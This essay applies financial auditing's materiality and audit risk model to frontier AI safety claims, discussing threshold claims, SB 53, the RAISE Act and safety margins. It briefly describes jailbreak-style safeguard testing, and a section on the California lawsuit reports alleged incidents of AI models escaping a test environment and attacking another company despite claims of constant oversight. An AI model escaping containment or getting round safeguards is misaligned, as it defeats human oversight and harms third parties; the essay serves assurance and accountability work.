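# Materiality and the audit risk model applied to frontier AI assurance

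## What financial auditors mean by materiality and audit risk

Financial auditors use materiality and the audit risk model to decide how much checking is enough. They cannot examine every transaction of a large company, so early in the work they decide how large an error in the accounts would have to be to matter, and how much risk of missing such an error is acceptable. The threshold for the size of an error is called materiality. To manage the risk of missing one, auditors use the audit risk model, which splits the risk of a wrong opinion into parts that depend on the accounts, the company's own controls and the auditor's tests. Both concepts appear in the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which national boards adopt with small changes, and in the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of listed companies' auditors.

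Researchers now propose audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The error that matters most in these audits is a false assurance that a model could not help someone kill large numbers of people. Auditors could borrow terms and some arithmetic from financial auditing, but accountants developed both for errors measured in money and for populations of transactions that an auditor can sample.

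### What an opinion promises

A company writes its accounts, and an auditor gives an opinion on them. According to ISA 200, which AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 200* (2025) reproduces for Australia, the purpose of an audit is to increase users' confidence in a financial report. The opinion covers only whether management has prepared the report, in all material respects, in accordance with a stated accounting framework. It gives no assurance about the company's future viability or how well management has run the business, so a company can collapse a year after a clean opinion even if the opinion was correct.

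Auditors provide reasonable assurance, which the AUASB defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Management may withhold records, colluding employees may forge documents, and auditors have no legal power of search. Users also expect an opinion within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, but the board says difficulty, time or expense does not justify omitting a procedure that has no alternative. Accountants can instead provide limited assurance, a lower level that requires fewer procedures and that companies often buy for their interim accounts.

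An audit opinion takes one of four forms. In a clean opinion, which the standards call "unmodified", the auditor reports no material problem. A qualified opinion is clean except for a stated matter that is material but confined, such as the auditor being unable to count the stock in one flooded warehouse. An adverse opinion means that the misstatements are material and so widespread that the accounts as a whole mislead, as they would if a company had invented sales across most of its business. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion because they could not obtain enough evidence and any undetected errors could be material and widespread.

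An auditor therefore cannot give a company the benefit of the doubt when there is too little evidence. If the auditor cannot obtain reasonable assurance and a qualified opinion would not tell users enough, the AUASB requires the auditor to disclaim an opinion or, where the law allows, withdraw from the engagement.

### Materiality and the thresholds below it

A misstatement is an error or omission, deliberate or not, in what a company reports. Under XRB's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2011), the New Zealand version of ISA 320, misstatements are material if, alone or together, they "could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of users" of those reports. The American test comes from a 1976 Supreme Court case, *TSC Industries v. Northway*. As PCAOB's *AS 2105* restates it, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor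 would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

These definitions depend on who the reader is. The XRB lets the auditor assume that readers know something about business, study the accounts with reasonable diligence and understand that auditors work to a level of materiality. It does not consider the effect on individual users with unusual needs. For public bodies, the main readers are often legislators and regulators, whose decisions need not be economic, and law and the public's need for information help to set the threshold. The readers of an AI developer's safety claim are much more like the readers of public bodies' accounts than like shareholders.

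To plan tests, the auditor has to express materiality as an amount, and the PCAOB requires one for the accounts as a whole. Auditors usually apply a percentage to a benchmark such as profit, revenue or total expenses. The XRB gives two examples: five percent of pre-tax profit for a profit-making manufacturer, and one percent of revenue or of expenses for a not-for-profit body. It adds that higher or lower percentages may be appropriate in the circumstances. For example, if a manufacturer has $40 million of pre-tax profit on $500 million of revenue, materiality is $2 million at five percent of profit but $5 million at one percent of revenue. The choice of benchmark alone can therefore more than double the error that an auditor accepts. Auditors choose the benchmark by judgement, considering what readers of the accounts look at and whether profit varies too much from year to year to serve as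 a base.

Even a payment far below the $2 million threshold may be material, for example if it went to a director's relative, so the auditor must weigh the nature of each uncorrected misstatement as well as its size. Yet both the XRB and the PCAOB acknowledge that it is not practicable to design tests to find misstatements that are material only because of their nature. This limitation matters little in accounting, where most errors that matter are also large, but it matters much more where errors cannot be measured in money.

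Small errors also add up. An auditor who looked only for errors of $2 million or more could miss five of $500,000 each, leaving the accounts wrong by $2.5 million. Aggregation risk is the XRB's term for the probability that uncorrected and undetected misstatements together exceed materiality. To keep that probability low, the auditor works to a lower figure called performance materiality, which might be $1.4 million in this example. The auditor sets this figure by judgment rather than by formula, based on knowledge of the company and the errors found in earlier audits.

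Tolerable misstatement applies the same caution to one account or one tested population. The FRC's British version of ISA 530, the standard on sampling, defines it as an amount that the auditor sets and then seeks assurance about. The PCAOB also uses the term for whole accounts and requires the amount to be below overall materiality. In an example from *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor tests every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 in the 50 items. Since the sample was a twentieth of the population, the auditor projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole and compares it with the tolerable misstatement. In a second example, the tolerable misstatement in a $1 million balance is $50,000. A projected error of $10,000 is comfortably below that limit, but one close to $50,000 may not leave enough margin, because the sample could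 have understated the true error.

### The three risks and the formula

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives a wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts, in practice by signing a clean one. The AUASB excludes the risk of condemning sound accounts, which it calls ordinarily insignificant. One reason is that the company protests and the auditor does more work, which tends to show that the accounts were right. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of ISA 530, makes the same distinction for samples. A sample that wrongly suggests a misstatement makes the audit less efficient, while one that wrongly suggests there is none makes it less effective and is more likely to lead to a wrong opinion.

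Audit risk has three components, which auditors assess for each assertion in the accounts, such as the assertion that the customers' debts on the books exist. Inherent risk is how likely the assertion is to contain a material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. It is high for an estimate of future warranty claims and usually low for a bank balance. Control risk is the risk that the company's controls will neither prevent such a misstatement nor detect and correct it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss a material misstatement that exists.

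Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company and exist whether or not an audit takes place. The auditor can assess them but can change only detection risk. The AUASB notes that ISA 315, the standard on risk assessment, requires separate assessments of inherent risk and control risk, and that inherent risk varies along a spectrum. In the United States, PCAOB's *AS 1101* requires auditors who want to rely on controls, and so assess control risk below its maximum, to obtain evidence from tests of those controls.

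Textbooks and audit firms write the relation as a product:

AR = IR × CR × DR

where AR is audit risk, IR inherent risk, CR control risk and DR detection risk. Neither ISA 200 nor AS 1101 prints this equation. Both describe audit risk as a "function" of the risk of material misstatement and detection risk, and the AUASB says only that some auditors find a mathematical model useful in planning. It regards the assessment of the risks as a matter of judgement, not of precise measurement.

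In planning, the auditor already has a target for audit risk and an assessment of the company's two risks, and solves for the remaining term:

DR = AR ÷ (IR × CR)

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk is then 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125, or 12.5%. The auditor's tests can miss up to one in eight of the material misstatements that get past the company's controls.

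Of 1,000 account balances with these risks, 800 would contain a material misstatement before controls. The controls would stop 400 of those. The auditor's tests would find 350 of the remaining 400 and miss 50, or 5% of the original 1,000, which is the risk the auditor set out to accept.

Detection risk moves against the other two, as these figures show. All of them are illustrations with audit risk held at 5%.

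| Inherent risk | Control risk | Allowed detection risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 80% | 100% | 6.25% |
| 80% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 100% |

In the second row, the auditor cannot rely on the company's controls, perhaps because nobody tested them, and the allowed detection risk is half that in the third row. The PCAOB says that the lower the detection risk has to be, the more evidence the auditor must obtain from direct tests of the accounts, by changing the tests' nature, timing or extent. For example, the auditor might write to customers to confirm their debts instead of reading the company's invoices, test at the year's end instead of some months earlier, or examine more items.

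The auditor may assign part of the allowance to analytical procedures, which compare the recorded figures with figures expected from other data. If those comparisons would miss half of all material misstatements, the detailed tests in the worked example can be allowed to miss a quarter, since 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The PCAOB ties sample size to this allowed risk of 0.25, tolerable misstatement, and the errors the auditor expects to find. A lower allowed risk requires a larger sample, and sampling statistics determine how much larger.

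A larger sample reduces only part of detection risk. Sampling risk, the chance that the tested items differ from the untested ones, falls as the sample grows. Non-sampling risk is everything else, such as choosing the wrong test or failing to recognise an error in a document. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who confirms every recorded debt with the customer who owes it will still not find debts the company never recorded.

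When inherent and control risk are above zero, the formula gives an audit risk of zero only if tests never miss a material misstatement, and the AUASB states that some detection risk will always exist. Auditors accept this risk because, as the PCAOB explains, they weigh the cost and time of examining all the data against the consequences of a wrong decision. Where that trade-off does not justify any uncertainty, the PCAOB writes, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data", which is expensive but possible for a company's ledger.

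### Where the formula came from

The equation grew out of the US profession's work on statistical sampling. *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* (Leslie, 1984) traced it to an appendix of SAS 39, the sampling standard that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued in 1981, and before that to an older statement, SAP 54. The SAS 39 version multiplied three risks: that internal control fails to catch a material error, that analytical review misses it, and that detailed tests miss it. In Leslie's example these are 30%, 40% and 25%, and their product is 3%.

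SAS 39 left inherent risk out of its formula. A footnote explained that inherent risk was difficult and potentially costly to quantify, so the standard set it at one, the most cautious value, while noting that experience showed it to be substantially lower. In 1983, SAS 47 made inherent risk a separate factor, which auditors could still leave at the maximum if assessing it was not worth the effort. With inherent risk at 25%, Leslie's 3% falls to 0.75% without any additional testing. He warned that auditors would use the new factor to cut their testing further than it justified, and his tables include the combination in the last row above, where the formula requires no detailed tests. His was one of several early objections to multiplying the risks together.

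Leslie also wrote that the 5% target had become a standard, although the appendix to SAS 39 seems to have used it only as an illustration. The worked example above uses 5% only because auditors do.

*Audit Sampling*, the PCAOB's version of SAS 39, kept an appendix that related the risk in detailed tests to the other sources of assurance. According to an earlier footnote to the appendix, which the PCAOB preserves, the model assumes that non-sampling risk is negligible because of the quality controls in effect. A paragraph in the main text had directed auditors to the appendix since 1983, but the PCAOB deleted that paragraph for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2010, in the same release that introduced AS 1101 with its looser wording about a "function". The multiplication has survived mostly as a planning aid.

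### Assurance of frontier AI today

"Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. Assurance about their dangers comes from testing the systems and reading what developers write about them. In a capability test, evaluators give a model tasks related to a particular danger, such as correcting a faulty laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice computer network, and compare its performance with a threshold set beforehand. In a safeguard test, they try to defeat the developer's protections, for example by wording a forbidden request so that the model no longer refuses it. Some developers also write risk reports, in which they use such results to argue that releasing or using a model is acceptable, and outside reviewers may check whether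 the evidence supports the argument.

Little of this resembles a financial audit yet. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products. Outsiders often cannot tell from these under what conditions a test was run, or whether the company softened or withheld an unfavourable result. When developers gave assessors more access, they usually did so under one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Financial auditors, by contrast, work on the premise that management will give them all relevant information and unrestricted access to staff. Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information would rigorously verify developers' safety and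 security claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. They define four AI Assurance Levels to grade the confidence such audits could give. They warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it or its users' behaviour changes.

A typical claim to verify is the threshold claim, a developer's statement that its model, with safeguards in place, stays below a stated level of dangerous capability. This is the most important type of claim for a catastrophic hazard, meaning a possible event so severe that a single occurrence is unacceptable. For example, a developer might state that its released model gives people without specialist training no significant help in making a biological weapon capable of mass casualties.

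In auditing terms, the developer is management, the threshold claim is the financial report, and the claim is misstated if the model gives such help with its safeguards in place. This could happen because the model is more capable than the tests showed, or because the safeguards fail against a method nobody tried. The developer may also have tested an earlier version of the model or left a bad result out of its report. Auditors count an omission as a misstatement, just as they do a wrong figure. Whoever signs a clean opinion on the claim takes on the risk that one of these things has happened and the audit missed it.

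## Whether any misstatement about a catastrophic hazard is tolerable

Before auditors can limit the risk of signing off on a misstated threshold claim, they need to decide which errors make it misstated. Financial auditors use materiality to decide this, which lets them tolerate errors that do not matter. Whether auditors of a catastrophic hazard can tolerate any errors depends on what "material" means.

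### Influence, size and nature

Accountants use "material" in three senses. The underlying sense is influence, meaning that an error is material if it could change what a reasonable reader decides. The other two, size and nature, are ways of judging influence. Size is an amount of money, such as the $2 million threshold for the manufacturer with $40 million of profit. Nature is what the error concerns, whatever its amount, as with the small payment to a director's relative.

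US guidance on the nature of misstatements comes from *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. The staff considered a company that had overstated its net income by 4%. Its managers and auditor called the error immaterial because no item was wrong by more than 5%. The staff disagreed. They accepted a percentage as a first step but wrote that exclusive reliance on one "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin is the staff's interpretation, not a rule of the Commission.

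The staff listed circumstances in which a small error may well be material. One is when the error turns a loss into a profit. If a company with $500 million of revenue lost $50,000 but reported a profit of $100,000, the error would be only 0.03% of revenue, or $150,000, but readers would wrongly believe the company made money. Another is when the error conceals an unlawful transaction. A company that records a $20,000 bribe as a consulting fee hides a crime without changing its reported profit.

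Several of the circumstances have a counterpart in a threshold claim. The counterparts below are illustrations and not part of the SEC staff's guidance.

| Circumstance in the SEC staff's list | Possible counterpart in a threshold claim |
|---|---|
| The error turns a loss into income | The error moves a test result from above the threshold to below it |
| It masks a change in earnings or other trends | It hides that each new model gives more help with weapons tasks than the last |
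| It conceals an unlawful transaction | It leaves out an incident that the developer had a legal duty to report |
| It affects compliance with regulation | It suggests that the developer ran tests it had skipped |
| It increases managers' pay | It permits a release on which executives' bonuses depend |

Size in money is of little use for judging misstatements in a threshold claim, because a missing test result has no dollar amount. The auditor has to judge materiality by influence and nature instead. Financial auditors can manage without tests for errors that are material only by nature, because most errors that matter are also large. An auditor of a threshold claim can't rely on size in this way and would need to work out beforehand how the claim could be wrong.

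The SEC guidance is also a limited model for safety audits. The staff used "qualitative" for circumstances that affect how an investor reads a figure in the accounts. They explicitly left open whether events may be material to investors for non-financial reasons, and mass casualties would be such a reason for most people.

One of the listed circumstances would do harm if auditors applied it mechanically to a catastrophic hazard. The staff told companies to consider whether an item can be measured precisely, and quoted an accounting standard under which the acceptable deviation may grow as the attainable precision falls. An error that is material in a company's unpaid bills may therefore be trivial in its estimate of what a lawsuit will cost. Readers of accounts expect a lawsuit estimate to be rough, but a report that a model is below a threshold gives them a yes-or-no answer. Applied to such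 reports, the same rule would excuse the largest errors about the hazards that developers understand least. Poor precision is a reason for developers to keep their results further from the threshold.

Materiality in the sense of influence carries over best, but it requires a reader who has a decision to make. For a threshold claim, that reader could be a regulator considering whether to intervene, a business choosing a supplier, or an employee wondering whether to report a concern. California's frontier AI law requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model, but the developer does not need official approval. The decision that depends most directly on the claim may therefore be the developer's own board's decision about the release.

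### The argument that no misstatement is tolerable

Because a single catastrophe is unacceptable, someone could infer that materiality has no place in an audit of a catastrophic hazard:

1. No amount of catastrophic harm is acceptable.
2. Materiality is an acceptable amount.
3. Therefore, an audit of a catastrophic hazard cannot have a materiality threshold.

If this is right, any error in a threshold claim would prevent a clean opinion. A developer that reported 1,200 test questions after asking 1,199 would fail, just as it would if it had hidden a dangerous result. Almost no developer could pass, and auditors would spend time on trivial errors that they could have spent looking for serious ones.

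The argument uses "amount" to mean both the scale of a catastrophe, measured in deaths or destruction, and the size of an error in a report, which is what materiality concerns. A company can accurately report an enormous loss and receive a clean opinion. Similarly, a developer that truthfully states that its model would help a novice make a biological weapon has misstated nothing, although the hazard is grave.

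Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, explicitly separates misstatement from materiality. The auditor examines a developer's public documents, not its models, and asks whether each document supports the safety conclusion it invites readers to accept. Samadi considers a claim ready for audit when readers can identify its subject, its scope, the threat it addresses, the threshold, the evidence, and the decision that follows. A mistake in any of these could be a misstatement, but it is material only if it would change the decision.

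Suppose a developer's threshold is a 50% success rate on a set of laboratory troubleshooting tasks, and it reports 12% when the true rate is 14%. The error is probably immaterial, because the model is still far below the threshold and nobody would decide differently. If the developer had reported 48% when the true rate was 51%, an error of about the same size would have falsely placed the model below the threshold.

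A defender of zero tolerance can reply that the claim itself is either true or false, so it cannot be wrong by a small amount. This is correct, but ordinary materiality also treats an error that reverses the conclusion as material, because it would clearly change a reader's decision. The two approaches disagree only about errors that leave the conclusion intact.

It can be hard to tell which errors those are. Suppose the developer reports 40% against the threshold of 50%. Testing an earlier version of the model lowered the score by three points, allowing too few attempts lowered it by four, and graders rejecting some correct answers lowered it by another four. Correcting any one error would leave the score below the threshold, but if the effects add up, the true rate is 51%. Auditors call this problem aggregation risk, and the SEC staff tell companies to consider errors both separately and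 together. The effects of errors in testing methods may not simply add up, however, so an auditor of a threshold claim cannot total them as an accountant totals overstatements. Repeating the test with all the errors corrected would be a better check.

Even the harmless error of two points could be material if the developer made it on purpose. The SEC staff say that managers' intent may be significant evidence that a misstatement is material, although it does not make it material. They reason that managers who deliberately alter a figure presumably believe that readers will care about it. Intent also matters for a threshold claim because outsiders rely on the developer for most of the evidence, and if it lowered one score deliberately, they have less reason to believe the others.

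Strong evidence on one point also cannot make up for a serious gap on another. Samadi scores documents in eight categories whose weights add up to 100, and gives the largest weight, 18, to safeguards and the risk that remains after them. A document with no marks in that category and full marks in the others would still score 82. Samadi calls the weights approximate and reports confidence in the evidence separately, but an auditor who relied on the total could pass a claim that lacked its most important support.

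Zero tolerance for error would not give certainty either, because audit risk would remain. An auditor who tolerates no error in the conclusion but accepts a 5% audit risk could still sign a false claim in up to five of every 100 audits. People who call for zero tolerance usually want zero audit risk, which no materiality threshold can achieve.

### Numerical limits on catastrophic risk

Saying that no amount of catastrophic harm is acceptable can mean that the harm is unacceptable when it happens, or that any chance of it is unacceptable. Regulators of hazardous industries act on the first reading but not the second. Aviation regulators, for example, treat every fatal crash as a failure but still let aircraft fly, and several regulators have written down how high a chance of harm they will accept.

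Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected such limits. In US aviation, the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. If aircraft flew 50 million hours a year, an illustrative figure, a type of failure exactly at this limit would occur about once every 20 years. Other regulators use two limits, with an unacceptable zone above and an acceptable zone below:

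| Hazard | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a member of the public, UK nuclear industry | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in 1 million per plant-year |
| Accident killing 1,000 people, UK transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 1 million per year |
| Accident killing 1,000 people, Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |

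When a risk falls between two such limits, many regulators require operators to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ so much that a hazard with an annual probability of one in 100 million would be acceptable under only one of them. Setting such a limit is therefore a choice about how much risk a society will bear. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and few had systematically compared costs with benefits.

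A limit on one part of a hazard has to be stricter than a limit on the whole, for much the same reason that auditors set performance materiality below materiality. The US launch industry used to have a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is close to the sum of the three old limits. If society set a limit for all catastrophic risk from an AI model, the limits for biological weapons and for cyberattacks would each have to be lower.

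Koessler and colleagues propose limits of this kind for frontier AI. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold concerns only what a model can do. They argue that anyone who releases a model accepts some level of risk, and give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. In 2024 they found that companies had begun to publish capability thresholds but did not appear to have clear limits on the harm they would accept. Setting a limit before estimating the risk makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

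They also explain why companies cannot yet rely on risk thresholds to decide whether to release a model. There is little data from past incidents, and risk estimates are especially unreliable for rare events with very large consequences. The information needed is also split, since companies know what their models can do and governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. One remedy they suggest is to ask separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the agent, so that no single assessor determines the final figure. For now, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

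These precedents concern accidents far smaller than the worst that people fear from AI, which gives some support to those who reject any chance of catastrophe. If a regulator kept the expected number of deaths constant, for example, a limit of one in a million per year for accidents that kill 1,000 people would become one in a billion for accidents that kill a million. People who think a global catastrophe is worse than the sum of its deaths would want a lower limit still. But these are arguments for a stricter limit, and a limit of zero would forbid nuclear power and commercial flight as well as AI.

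The precedents support the case against zero tolerance, but they are less useful to auditors. An engineer can support a claim about an aircraft part with tests of the part and records of past failures, while a developer has no comparable evidence about an attack that has never happened. An auditor could check whether the developer used a sensible estimation method and left nothing out, but could not confirm that the true probability is below one in a million. Reasonable assurance is more realistic for claims about capabilities, because evaluators can at least test them.

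Financial auditors set materiality themselves, after considering what readers need, but AI auditors should not choose the limit on risk. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is too much. An auditor could take the limit from a regulator, or from a published company policy where no regulator has set one. The auditor would then judge which errors in the claim could hide that the developer had crossed the limit.

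### Probability and magnitude

American securities law has a test for whether information about an event that may never happen is material, set by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988). According to *The Two Faces of Materiality* (2013), Basic denied three times that it was in merger talks, and its share price rose when the truth came out. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, and Basic argued that the talks had not been material.

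The U.S. Supreme Court held that the materiality of merger talks depends at any given time on how probable the merger is, balanced against how large it would be in relation to the company's activity as a whole. Lawyers call this the probability/magnitude test. Under it, merger talks can be material before the parties agree in principle on price and structure. The Court also held that information does not become material merely because a company has denied it.

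Suppose a developer's evidence implies a one in 10,000 chance that releasing a model leads to an attack. The figures here are illustrative, and the Court asked for a balance of probability and magnitude without giving a formula, so multiplying the two is only one way to apply the test. If the attack would kill a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths, and any reasonable member of the public would want to know about that. If the attack would cause $1 billion of property damage and kill nobody, the expected loss is $100,000, well below the manufacturer's materiality threshold of $2 million.

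The answer would be different for shareholders, even for the attack that kills a million people. They cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so a one in 10,000 chance that the catastrophe destroys the company costs them on average 0.01% of their investment, which is below any ordinary percentage threshold for materiality. The same fact can be highly material to everyone who might be harmed, so an audit of a threshold claim has to state whose decisions it serves. An auditor who applied the securities test, which is based on a reasonable investor, would make the largest hazards look unimportant.

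In an audit, the test works better when applied to missing information than to the catastrophe itself. Suppose the developer left out a test result that raises the estimated chance of the attack from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. That omission hides an increase of 90 expected deaths, while an error in the number of test questions hides none. Zero tolerance treats the two alike, but the Court's test distinguishes them even if the estimates are rough.

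An AI developer might make an argument like Basic's about price and structure, and say that a warning sign is not material until further tests confirm that the model has crossed a threshold. By the Court's reasoning, an unconfirmed sign can be material if the possible harm is large enough. This is only an analogy, because the decision concerns securities investors and does not bind AI auditors. But auditors will often find unconfirmed signs, and a rule that ignored them would leave out much of the evidence.

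Very large magnitudes make the test unstable, however. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people gives an expected toll of eight deaths, so almost any information about extinction becomes material, and the auditor can again tolerate no misstatement. Probability estimates may also differ widely. If the developer estimates one in a million and a critic estimates one in 100, their expected tolls differ by a factor of 10,000, and no audit procedure can settle the dispute. An auditor can more often judge whether a missing fact would have moved a result across a threshold set in advance.

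### How California and New York use the word

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies materiality to statements about catastrophic AI risk. It bars developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not make such statements about their compliance with it. The ban on misstatements about catastrophic risk would cover a false claim about whether a model crosses a biological weapons threshold.

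The act does not define "material" or "materially", or name the reader whose decisions count. Its findings state that reporting should give "the government and the public" accurate information. This suggests a court should ask what would matter to officials and citizens rather than investors.

The word "material" also appears in California's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition therefore sets a number for severity but not for likelihood, and Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold using both. A court could use the probability/magnitude test to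 fill the gap. It might find that a chance of one in 10,000 is a material risk if a million people could die, but not if 51 could.

SB 53 settles one question that Koessler and colleagues left open. They recommend that, where a hazard already exists, a limit should apply to the increase that AI causes. They were unsure whether the starting point should include competitors' AI systems, and warned that each company could then excuse its recklessness by pointing to the others. Under the act, information from a model does not count if it is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore use this exception for information found in a textbook, but not for information available only from a rival's chatbot.

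The ban does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Auditors count an honest mistake as a misstatement, so a threshold claim could be materially misstated and still lawful. But once an auditor has told the developer about an error, the developer would find it hard to argue that repeating the claim was reasonable.

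The penalty depends on the severity of the violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, and the clause that sets it mentions only large developers. A company with $500 million of revenue might set its materiality threshold at one percent of revenue, or $5 million. The maximum fine for one materially false statement about mass casualties would be $1 million. Because that is below the threshold, accountants would need to rely on the nature of the violation to call the fine material.

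*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the act for providing no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to start from media reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but it does not require them to hire an auditor. A false claim about a threshold could therefore go uncorrected for a long time if nobody leaks evidence against it.

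A reader's comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, raises a different worry, that companies have a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk because any statement about it might later count as materially false. The act limits this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the results, when they release a new model. Executives can still avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts, and developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. The objection is therefore strongest for voluntary statements, which often go beyond what the law requires.

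New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally said that developers could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in documents they produced under the act, according to the National Law Review's summary. The replacement bill (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's wording and the same good-faith exception. The new ban also covers statements outside the required documents, and a prosecutor no longer has to show that the developer knew a statement was false. But it no longer expressly mentions omissions, which are an easy way to misstate a threshold claim. A court could still find a statement misleading because of what the developer left out. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

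A California lawsuit shows what a dispute over such statements can look like. In November 2026, the state Attorney General's Office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* that it was suing OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The claims include public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that its testing was strictly controlled and constantly overseen. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has investigated the problem openly.

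An auditor of that assurance would again face the aggregation problem. One brief escape that harmed nobody might be immaterial, but 80 incidents, if the allegation is true, would be hard to reconcile with a claim of constant oversight.

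## Safety margins as a limit on tolerable error

An auditor of a threshold claim can tolerate an error that does not change the conclusion, so the tolerable error depends on how far the developer's result lies from the threshold. A safety margin is a distance that the developer commits to keeping between its result and the threshold. It resembles a financial auditor's performance materiality, and if the comparison holds, an auditor could use the margin as a limit on tolerable error.

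### How a margin sets tolerable error

For the manufacturer with a materiality threshold of $2 million, a performance materiality of $1.4 million leaves $600,000 for undetected errors. A developer whose threshold is a 50% success rate on laboratory troubleshooting tasks could likewise decide to treat any model that scores above 40% as having crossed it. It would then claim to be below the threshold only if

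E ≤ T − M

where E is the measured result, T the threshold and M the margin, here ten points. Errors that together lower the score by less than ten points cannot then hide a crossing. Some results are multiples, such as how many times more likely a novice is to succeed with a model's help. For these the margin is a factor, k, and the rule becomes E × k ≤ T. With a threshold of 3 times and a factor of 1.5, the developer could make the claim only for results up to 2 times.

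The comparison with performance materiality is weaker on who sets the figure. A developer sets its own safety margin, whereas a financial auditor sets performance materiality and the company has no say in it. A thin margin lets the developer release more capable models with fewer safeguards, so an auditor should check whether the margin is wide enough before relying on it. A safety margin also usually has to allow for changes after the test, while performance materiality allows for errors in accounts of a past year.

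### Margins in the EU Code and company frameworks

Developers can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, makes margins part of the decision to release a model. Signatories define measurable capability tiers for the most serious risks and include a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for changes in the model, such as capability gains after testing, and for the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. It also has to allow for weak testing, including under-elicitation, which means failing to draw out a model's best performance.

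The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't set its size. Signatories must describe their margins in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. An auditor could check that a developer had considered each kind of uncertainty, but could not compare the developer's margin with a number in the Code.

One of the Code's examples of uncertainty is the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which signatories take into account much as financial auditors consider errors from earlier audits. Suppose, for illustration, that later, more thorough testing had raised the scores of a developer's last four models by three, five, eight and four points. That developer could hardly defend a safety margin of two points.

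Company frameworks also mention margins without giving their size. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit the Code and California's law, says that OpenAI incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk. Its example is a rule about the burden of proof, under which OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. OpenAI applied such a rule in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

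An auditor would find this rule useful because it counts uncertainty against the developer, as an audit does with missing evidence. But it doesn't settle how large the margin should be, since somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule out a capability. Once a developer concedes that a model may have crossed a threshold, its claim that the model is safe depends on the safeguards, and the margin has to cover the chance that they fail.

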